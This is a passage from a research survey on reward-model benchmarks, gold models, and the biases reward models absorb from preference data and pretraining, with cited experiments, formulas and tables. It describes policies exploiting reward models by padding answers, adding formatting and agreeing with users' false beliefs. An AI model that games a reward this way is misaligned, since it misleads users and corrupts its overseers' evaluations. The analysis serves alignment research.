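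Wang and colleagues also object that GPT-4 chose the better response for some Chat Hard prompts. Many public preference datasets use GPT-4 as the annotator, and it tends to rate its own responses, and those of models trained to imitate it, higher than others. A reward model trained on such data learns GPT-4's preferences, and the benchmark then counts agreement with GPT-4 as accuracy. This mechanism is plausible, but they cite earlier work for it and don't estimate how many points it adds to scores. It affects only some prompts in one of the four sections, so it could change the order of closely ranked models but not produce a high total by itself.

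Contamination is a separate problem, in which test items or close copies end up in the training data. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and responses for runs as short as five words, had a language model examine the matches, and found no real contamination. Such searches find copied text, but developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without copying, by keeping whichever data and settings raise the score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a possible sign of this when they built *RewardBench 2*. Scores on the old and new versions matched less closely for other groups' models than for models they had trained themselves. They suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

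### High scores and human votes

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Most of the top models were first-generation Skywork reward models or derived from them. The top 20 were therefore far from independent, and a researcher who picks two highly ranked models for variety may get two closely related ones.

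One of the newer benchmarks measures agreement with people directly. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues released in 2024, includes 16,000 pairs labelled by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Liu and colleagues report these scores, among others:

| Model | RewardBench | Agreement with Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
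| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 84.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, first generation | 92.5 | 62.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 52.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 0.6B | 85.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama) | 96.4 | 77.3 |

Across the 24 reward models in their results that predate the V2 series, the correlation between RewardBench score and agreement with Arena voters is −0.03. Leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which agrees with the voters barely more often than chance, raises it to 0.17. Before the V2 series, a model's RewardBench score was therefore almost useless for predicting how well it agreed with Arena voters. The vote scores mostly fall between 57 and 64, and this narrow range makes any relation harder to detect, but a researcher choosing a gold model would have been choosing from the same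 range.

Noise in the votes cannot fully explain the 64% agreement, because the V2 model predicted 77% of voters' choices. Within the V2 series, the two scores tend to rise together. Part of the V2 advantage might come from its large pool of public training data, if that pool included other votes from the same website.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 39 reward models with the same method, each on a different public preference dataset. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes agreed with the PPE voters most often (69.4%) but came near the bottom on RewardBench (74.5%). The model with the best RewardBench score (88.1%) agreed with the voters only 62.8% of the time. The Arena model had an advantage because the PPE votes came from the same website as its training data. Even so, a researcher using RewardBench to choose among these 39 models would have passed over the one that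 best predicted human votes.

Ono and colleagues used a first-generation 8B Skywork model as gold. Liu and colleagues ran the 8B model from that generation on public preference pairs and asked people to judge a sample. When the model's preference matched the existing label, people agreed with both in 69% of cases. When it differed from the label, people agreed with the model in 57% of cases, only slightly more often than chance.

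### Where the Skywork labels came from

Skywork-Reward-V2 matches voters' choices much more often than its predecessors do, even though people labelled only a small part of its training data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of these pairs. The team then used two stages to decide which labels to trust.

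The first stage began with the 80,000 pairs used to train the earlier Skywork models. For each pair, language models labeled the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what qualities the user would want, then wrote a guideline for judging the responses. Human annotators then checked the pair against the guideline. They could consult search engines and chatbots, and they had a language model run any code, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

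The human labels mainly guided automatic labelling. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs labelled by people. For each human-labelled pair that it got wrong, they fetched eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair it got right, they fetched fewer the more confident it was, such as four at a confidence of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. After eight rounds, the team had accumulated about a million pairs.

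The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. A pair stayed in if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label, and language models judged the rest. A second reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, helped with the filtering, which left 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues call this second model a gold reward model, but they used it to select training data, not as the truth in an experiment.

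Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final set, received full human verification. Their staffing figures suggest an even smaller number. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, which is less than 0.5% of the set.

After eight rounds guided by these few human labels, reward models averaged 83 across the benchmarks, compared with about 74 when language models and a reward model did all the filtering and correction. The gain also depended on how people labelled. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised an average score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who also had the written guidelines and could use search engines and chatbots raised the same starting score by 3.2 points.

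The benchmarks mostly reward judgments that someone has checked, and people's first reactions contribute little. Informed preferences are arguably the ones worth learning, since someone who discovers that a fluent answer is false will usually stop preferring it. But the annotators also followed a guideline a language model had drafted, instead of their own taste. They worked first on objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences, and that a single reward model may not capture how much people differ.

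The labels are therefore most trustworthy where one response is clearly better. On an internal set of human judgments, the 8B Llama version of V2 agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. That is encouraging, although the team that designed the labelling also assembled the test. As a gold model, V2 would probably be more reliable for factual questions and code than for tone, humour or stories.

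### What a score predicts about optimisation

A benchmark could measure human preference poorly and still identify reward models that lead to good policies. Several studies have tested this, but they measure policy quality differently. Some treat another reward model's scores as ground truth, some check whether answers are correct, and only one of those described here used human judgments.

Wen and colleagues used reward models as the truth. For each pairing of a gold model and a proxy among their ten models, they measured how often the two agreed on RewardBench's response pairs. They then optimised one policy against the proxy and another directly against the gold model, and calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy delivered:

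$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A value of 1 means that using the proxy caused no loss in gold score. The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies, as also happened with the judge checkpoints of Raychev and colleagues. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly.

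This evidence is circular as a test of whether reward models track human preferences. The ten models shared a base and preference data, so any bias they had in common became part of the ground truth. The result shows only that agreeing with a gold model on fixed pairs partly predicts scoring well by that gold model's standards.

Kim and colleagues avoided the circularity by working on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. They had a policy write 1,024 solutions to each problem in a set of 500, let each of 14 reward models select among them, and checked the selected answers. To put a number on overoptimization, they compared the curve of the true reward, $f$, with the curve of the proxy's score, $g$, as optimisation increased:

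$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

In this formula $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the largest value reached. If the proxy's score follows the true reward exactly, $\gamma$ is zero. The researchers then built 16 versions of a maths benchmark and calculated how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each version's scores explained (r²). These are five of the versions, with results for a policy specialised in maths:

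| Correct response | Wrong response | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solution | GPT-4 without RLHF (the RewardBench design) | 0.03 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

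In the last two versions, a reward model got credit only if it scored every correct response above every wrong one. The results suggest that RewardBench's maths pairs failed because of how they were constructed, and that a fixed set of responses can predict overoptimization well. The highest figure is probably partly due to luck, since there were 14 reward models and 16 designs to choose from. But the pattern was similar for a general-purpose policy, where r² ranged from 0.01 for the RewardBench design to 0.84 for the best one. Kim and colleagues also caution against designing a benchmark purely to predict $\gamma$. One design with a correlation near 0.9 predicted PPO results less well (0.74) than another (above 0.83).

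In the same study, Kim and colleagues ran a rare test of a gold model against known answers. They repeated the analysis with a 7B Skywork maths model, instead of the answers, supplying the true reward. The r² fell from 0.94 to 0.88 for the best design and from 0.03 to 0.02 for the RewardBench design, so a researcher who had only the gold model would have reached the same conclusion about both designs as one who had the answers. But Kim and colleagues had chosen this gold model because it was the best at picking correct answers from 64 attempts. Researchers can't select a gold model that way for stories or advice, which have no answer key.

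Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 with such problems in mind. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Models typically score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues chose correctness over human preference as the standard because preferences are subjective. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, and people checked every maths item. For the 475 factual questions, two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate, so some of the correctness labels still come from LLM judges.

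Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, most of which have correct answers. The correlation between benchmark score and test performance was 0.87. This is the strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks, because it covers many models and several kinds of task. However, the optimisation was mild. Choosing among 16 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8, whereas Gao and colleagues optimised up to a divergence of 10.

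The link between benchmark scores and policy performance was weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. Very poor reward models led to worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same, near 60. The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on a different set of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but gave much worse results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe of a highly ranked reward model, instead of using the ranked model itself.

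RewardBench 2 improves on the original RewardBench but is no better at identifying reward models that agree with Arena voters. Across the 24 older reward models in Liu and colleagues' results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and agreement with votes is 0.04. It rises to 0.31 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, whose RewardBench 2 score of 76.7 is as high as any of the 24. A benchmark that predicts well which reward models will select correct answers can therefore still be a poor guide to which ones share people's preferences.

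Wang and colleagues provide a smaller example that uses LLM judges' ratings as the ground truth. They trained a 70B Llama model against each of three reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The starting model scored 62.4. The reward model with the best score on RM-Bench, a test designed to expose style bias, raised this only to 69.8. The second-best raised it to 87.0, and the one with the lowest RM-Bench score raised it to 80.7. Answer length also had much less effect on the best-scoring reward model than on the second-best. If the LLM judges favoured longer answers, they would have underrated the policy trained against the best-scoring reward model, so the reversal might be due to the judges' length bias rather than a fault in RM-Bench.

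Human judgments of the trained policies would settle that question, and Frick and colleagues collected them for PPE. They trained language models using different reward models, let people on Chatbot Arena vote on the results, and compared the votes with the reward models' scores on their benchmark. Liu and colleagues describe the relation between the votes and the scores as strong, and cite the PPE work among several studies that found weak or even inverse relations between RewardBench scores and later performance. Of the benchmarks discussed here, PPE therefore has the best claim to measure something that people notice after training. But Frick and colleagues tested how good a reward model is to train against, while a gold model has to judge policies trained against other reward models. A reward model could be good for training without being good at judging those policies.

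## What do reward models learn from preference data besides preference?

A reward model can learn to score longer answers higher because longer answers won more often in its training data. Researchers have found similar effects for lists, bold type, jargon, vagueness, confident wording and flattery. People do like some of these features, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned a preference correctly or exaggerated it.

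### How a small imbalance turns into points

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In most pairs, the two responses are nearly equal in length. An invented example shows how even a modest imbalance can teach a reward model to give longer responses higher scores.

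Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. In 20 pairs, the extra words add useful information, and people choose the longer response 15 times. In the other 80, the extra words are padding that nobody minds, and people choose the longer response 40 times. Overall, people choose the longer response in 55 of the 100 pairs.

Now take a reward model that can measure length but can't yet tell information from padding. If it gives the longer response a bonus of $b$ points, the Bradley–Terry formula makes its average loss

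$$L(b) = -0.55 \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-b}} - 0.45 \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{b}}$$

Without a bonus for length, the loss is 0.693. The loss is lowest, at 0.688, when the bonus is $b = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. Training moves towards even this tiny reduction, so the model ends up adding 0.20 points for length in all 100 pairs, including the 80 where length is worth nothing. A model that could detect useful information would reach a loss of 0.667 by adding 1.10 points in the 20 informative pairs and none elsewhere. Training therefore favours rewarding useful information if the network can detect it, but length is much easier to detect.

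The error does more harm once a policy optimises the score. If the model adds 0.20 points for every 100 extra words, a policy can gain 2 points by adding 1,000 words of padding, which the formula converts to a predicted 88% chance that people prefer the padded answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content, so training amplifies even a weak preference for format.

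More preference data doesn't always reveal what people wanted. Lamparth and colleagues note that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, however large the set. If the informative answers in the data were exactly the long ones, no number of comparisons could show whether people wanted information or length.

### A hundred pairs are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured how little data it takes to create a format bias. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every sample that contained the format they were studying. Then they added a few pairs of responses that differed only in that format, and labelled the response that used it as preferred. They trained an 8B Llama reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that also differed only in format.

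| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses the version with a list | Chooses the version with bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. The experiment makes the bias unusually easy to learn, because only format can explain the added labels and no other pair contradicts them. The model also slightly favored bold type when its preference data contained none, so some of that preference must come from elsewhere, possibly the pretrained model.

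In ordinary data the imbalance is weaker but affects many more pairs. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of preferred responses contained a list, against 31.7% of the others. For bold type the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, 42.8% of preferred responses contained bold type, against 16.8% of the others. The two sets contain different responses, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that GPT-4's labels give a reward model stronger evidence in favor of bold type than human votes do.

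The biases carried over to policies. The researchers had their reward models score five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a Llama policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The policy already used lists and bold type often, and training with the biased rewards made it use them more.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can test what a reward model rewards by giving it two versions of a response that differ in a single feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed one kind of formatting at a time from responses and tested which version seven preference models chose. ArmoRM, which led the open models in the original RewardBench results, chose the version with bold type 98% of the time. FsfairX chose bold type 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15% of the time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to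 remove several biases, chose bold type less often than FsfairX did (77.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

Deleting asterisks is simple, but removing jargon or flattery means having a language model rewrite the response, which changes other things as well. *RATE* (2024) gives an example that tests whether starting with a vowel affects a text's score. One original started with a vowel, contained typing errors and scored −7.6. The rewrite started with a consonant and scored −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But the language model had also corrected the typing errors. When it rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The method therefore discards the original and compares the two rewrites, since the language model has cleaned up both.

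*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method and added human judgments. GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three crowd workers judged each pair for the first four features. Three of the researchers judged each vagueness pair, because those questions needed expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the 80,000 Skywork pairs, judged the same responses.

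The reward models chose differently from the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, while random choice would do so in about 50%. The models chose the lengthened version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. For the version with added jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human figures could be off by up to ten points, which is much less than either gap. Raters also split on some pairs, so part of the 39.4% reflects disagreement among people rather than model error.

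The researchers also measured the correlation between the amount of each feature and being chosen. Averaged over the five features, it was +0.36 for a reward model's choices, which indicates a moderate preference for the features, and −0.12 for people's, which indicates a mild dislike.

The training data may explain why reward models accept jargon more often than people do. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. Jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary responses, but in the controlled pairs it came without any extra expertise. People rejected the response with jargon in about four out of five of those pairs, while the reward models chose it almost half the time.

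### When people really do like lists

A reward model that favours lists might be representing human preferences accurately. Arena voters chose responses with lists more often, so a model that ignored this would predict their votes less well. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues count any departure from 50% as bias, which assumes that people are indifferent to format. ArmoRM's 98% preference for bold type is therefore not enough on its own to determine how much of that preference is excessive.

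Human judgments of the same pairs support the objection for structure, but not for padding or jargon. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, as often as people did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. People do prefer structure, and the models learned that preference at about the right strength. However, the models chose padded and jargon-heavy versions about twice as often as people did.

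However, a reward model can choose flattering responses about as often as people do and still disagree with them about which ones to choose. The reward models chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did, but contradicted the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs.

An attempt to remove these biases supports the same conclusion. The researchers created between 500 and 1,000 new training pairs per feature, in which the losing response had the feature and the winning one didn't, and trained the reward models further on these. Disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and by 23 for vagueness. For padding, the models chose the longer version 15 points less often, but disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, so they chose it less often without getting much better at choosing it in the right cases. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, as expected if the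 training removed a preference that people share, although a change of that size could be chance. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a researcher using them to choose a gold model would have seen almost no difference between the biased and repaired versions.

These tests have limits even with people involved. For the length pairs, the study told GPT-4o to make the response longer and change nothing else, so the result concerns padding. People who reject padding may still want a longer answer when it adds information. Preferences also depend on the task. A list suits a packing question better than a letter of condolence, and the study used only single English questions with no preceding conversation. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people may notice a feature more when it is the only difference, and so react to it more strongly than in ordinary use.

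Pairs with equal content also can't show how much weight formatting should get relative to a mistake. That requires pairs in which style and correctness conflict. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

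None of the five reward models that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested passed. An older one, based on a small network called DeBERTa, usually preferred the correct solution to the wrong answer when the correct solution was padded, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues think they overcorrected. A recent gold model may therefore underrate long answers, and researchers who use one in an experiment could mistake a remedy that only shortens responses for one that improves them.

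All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, every model scored the one without hedging higher. The researchers decided how an unbiased model should score these answers without asking raters, and many people may also dislike hedging. But someone who knew an answer was wrong would be unlikely to want it stated more confidently.

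### Votes that went against style

Real votes avoid the problems of rewriting. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs of responses, drawn from 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter response over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. Five reward models scored the voter's choice higher in 32.8% of pairs on average, ranging from 20.3% for RM-Mistral-7B to 50.7% for InternLM2-7B.

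The low average partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. If 60% of voters preferred the longer response in every pair, a model that always predicted the majority would be right about 60% of all votes but wrong about every vote in this set, because the set includes only votes for the shorter response. A score below 50% therefore doesn't prove that a model overrates style. To prove that, one would also need its accuracy on similar pairs in which voters chose the longer response.

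What happened when the researchers edited the reward models is more informative. A reward model's last step multiplies its internal representation of the response, a long list of numbers $h$, by a list of weights $w$ to get the score. The researchers trained a second, small network to pick out a coordinate for each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. They found the direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as a feature increases, and subtracted part of that direction from the weights:

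$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the new score has no linear relation to the feature's coordinate on the data used to find $C$. The researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by more than two percentage points. For each new dataset, the method then picks up to four features to correct, using the responses and their scores but not the votes.

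Agreement with the voters in Arena-StyleConflict rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The edited models would presumably do worse on pairs where voters chose the longer response, but they lost at most two points on ordinary preference pairs. Much of the weight these models gave to style therefore contributed little to predicting ordinary preferences. For RM-Mistral-7B, whose agreement rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, nearly all of that weight seems to have been unnecessary.

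The editing also changed what policies learned. Training against the original RM-Mistral-7B lengthened a 4B Qwen3 model's answers from an average of 274 words to 331, while training against the edited version lengthened them only to 285. An LLM judge rated the answers' quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. For a 3B Llama model, the two ratings were nearly equal, at 4.02 and 4.01. The editing therefore changed style without a visible loss of quality, but no people rated these answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether users would be happier with them.

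### When the labels themselves are wrong

Everything so far could happen even if labels recorded people's choices perfectly. Raters can also make mistakes, picking a response they would reject after checking the facts. How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes cancel out.

Suppose a user states a false belief, one response agrees with it and another corrects it. Careful raters would choose the agreeing response 40% of the time. If a quarter of all labels flip at random, the agreeing response wins

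$$0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.45$$

of the pairs. The correction still wins more often, so the ranking survives. Now suppose that the mistakes run one way, and a quarter of the correction's wins go to the agreeing response because agreement is pleasant to read. It then wins

$$0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.55$$

of the pairs, and the reward model learns to prefer it. Only 15% of the labels are wrong this time, compared with 25% before, yet the ranking has reversed. More data of the same kind would only make the model surer of it.

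Checking whether raters agree doesn't reliably catch such mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labeling conditions can skew many raters' judgments in the same direction. Their labels then agree, so a filter that discards disputed pairs doesn't remove the error.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when a leaning towards agreement enters the reward. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. For a given prompt, take every pairing of an agreeing response $a$ with a correcting response $c$, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

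$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(a \succ c)}{1 - P(a \succ c)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity gives agreeing responses a higher average score exactly when $B$ is positive. If the choices follow Bradley–Terry only roughly, $B$ must exceed a margin that grows as the fit worsens.

A few excellent corrections in the preference data can make a reward model favour correction overall, even if raters slightly prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if one agreeing response is compared with ten corrections, it might win 55% of the time against each of nine bland ones (log-odds of 0.2) and 1% of the time against an excellent one (log-odds of −4.6). The average log-odds is about −0.28, so the reward is higher for correction on average.

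Shapira and colleagues then looked for such a tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions and added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n chose agreeing responses more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

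The models rewarded correction on most questions, but optimisation makes answers worse on a large minority, which a single overall rate of sycophancy would hide. The experiment doesn't establish that raters caused the tilt, because nobody measured $B$ on real raters for these questions. A reward model that can't identify the right answer could also score a confident, agreeing response higher.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the leaning toward agreement is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Chatbot Arena works this way. If the conjecture holds, Arena votes are an imperfect standard for gold models on questions that users often get wrong, even though the votes record real preferences.

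Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that a reward fitted to a Gemma model's preferences still favored sycophancy, even though the model was guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages it. The LLM judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

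Sycophancy is also harder to remove from a trained reward model than length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues could reduce biases about length, hedging and answer order by deleting a few directions from a model's internal representation, but this didn't work well for sycophancy. A likely reason is that sycophancy depends on the prompt, since a false statement is only sycophantic if the user already believes it.

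### Rebuilding a gold score from simple features

The experiments above examine one feature at a time. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) tests how much of a gold score a few simple features can reproduce together. The gold model was StarlingRM-34B, which was trained on AI-generated labels and was among the best on RewardBench at the time. Kim and Seo wrote reward formulas by hand, trained 7B Llama policies against each with PPO, and checked every 500 steps whether the gold score rose along with the formula's score.

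The simplest formula counted words. A second multiplied the word count by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, and a third multiplied that result by how closely the response matched the topic of the question. The final formula kept this product for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it dropped length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's score and the gold score during training, where 1 means they always rose and fell together.

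| Hand-written reward | Trained on Anthropic's prompts | Trained on AlpacaFarm's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length, without repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length, without repetition, on topic | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a separate rule for questions with a definite answer | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The gold model rewarded more than length. When the policy was trained on word count alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. A GPT-4 judge rated the wordy policy more favorably, still preferring it to its starting point in 67.5% of comparisons on one benchmark. But a policy that learned to write long, varied, relevant answers could raise the gold score throughout training without any preference data.

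The formula captured only part of the gold model, despite the correlation of 0.99. That correlation comes from about ten checkpoints of a single run, and any two quantities that rise throughout training have a rank correlation of 1. On RewardBench, the formula picked the right response 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the gold model. The gold model had therefore learned much about code, mathematics and safety that the formula lacked. On general chat prompts, though, much of that knowledge isn't needed to raise the gold score, so a rising score there is weak evidence that a policy's answers have become more accurate or insightful.

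Kim and Seo also trained a policy directly against the gold model and tested it on a large collection of ordinary language tasks, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. Its score fell from 34.9 to 17.3, while the policy trained on the final formula stayed at 34.9. Long answers get lower overlap scores, so some of the drop may be due to style rather than lost ability. The gold-trained policy's win rate with a GPT-4 judge had risen from 23.2% to 44.0%.

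## How much of the bias comes from the pretrained model underneath?

Some of a reward model's biases may predate its preference data. Developers build reward models from language models, which have already learned word patterns from vast amounts of text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, for example, found a slight preference for bold type in a model trained without any bold type. A gold model's scores can therefore reflect human preferences, biases in the preference data, or biases in the original language model.

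### A scoring head on a finished network

Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and replace its last layer with a scalar head, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes. The head's weights $w$ turn the network's internal representation $h$ into a score. The billions of other parameters start with the values they had in the language model.

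Preference training then adjusts the weights. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ represent the preferred and rejected responses in a pair, one training step changes the head by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - P)\,(h^+ - h^-)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the preferred response and $\eta$ sets the step size. The weights move only in directions in which the two responses of some training pair differ. Suppose the network represents the contrast between freedom and friendship as a separate direction, and no pair in the data differs along it. Then the data cannot determine how the model scores that contrast. Developers generally adjust the deeper layers too, which blurs this picture, but those layers start from what the language model learned.

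An experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) suggests how much the preference data can leave undetermined. The researchers froze a 2B Gemma model, independently trained ten reward heads on it with the same preference data, and scored RewardBench's preferred responses. The variance between heads averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points. A 2-point shift in one response's score is enough to turn an even preference into an 88% preference. Part of this spread may be harmless, since only the differences between a head's scores affect its preferences.

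Those ten heads shared a base, so their differences did not come from it. Changing the base changes $h$ itself, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that methods which account only for the limited number of preference pairs miss this uncertainty. Differences between reward models matter most when the models are used as gold models, because gold models have to score unfamiliar responses. Reward models that perform alike on their training data can give sharply different scores once a policy's responses move away from that data, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).

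### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading reward models from RewardBench score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token meant that the results didn't depend on a researcher's choice of responses to test. Two of the models came from one developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

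The Llama model scored "freedom" only slightly higher than "LOVE" (3.36 versus 3.25), a gap that the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 53% preference. Across all ten models, similarity in RewardBench rank predicted how similarly two models ranked tokens much better than a shared base did, though a shared base still added some predictive power. Rank and base are hard to separate, because three of the four Gemma models ranked in the top five and all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th.

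The study also found that reward models tend to score common words higher, in some cases even after controlling for how positive the words are. It suggests that this bias may carry over from the pretrained model, because language models learn to give common words high probability.

They then compared the reward models with people. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model would order about 65% of pairs as the visitors did, while two reward models would agree on about 78%. Some disagreement is expected, because the visitors saw pictures and weren't a representative sample. Still, the reward models depart from this human ranking in similar ways, which could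 come from similar preference data or similar pretraining text.

At least one difference between the models' rankings and the visitors' probably comes from preference data. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the average rank across models was about 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses in data meant to make models harmless.

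### Love, freedom and the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by most of the same group, tested ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The prompts were 54 variations of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

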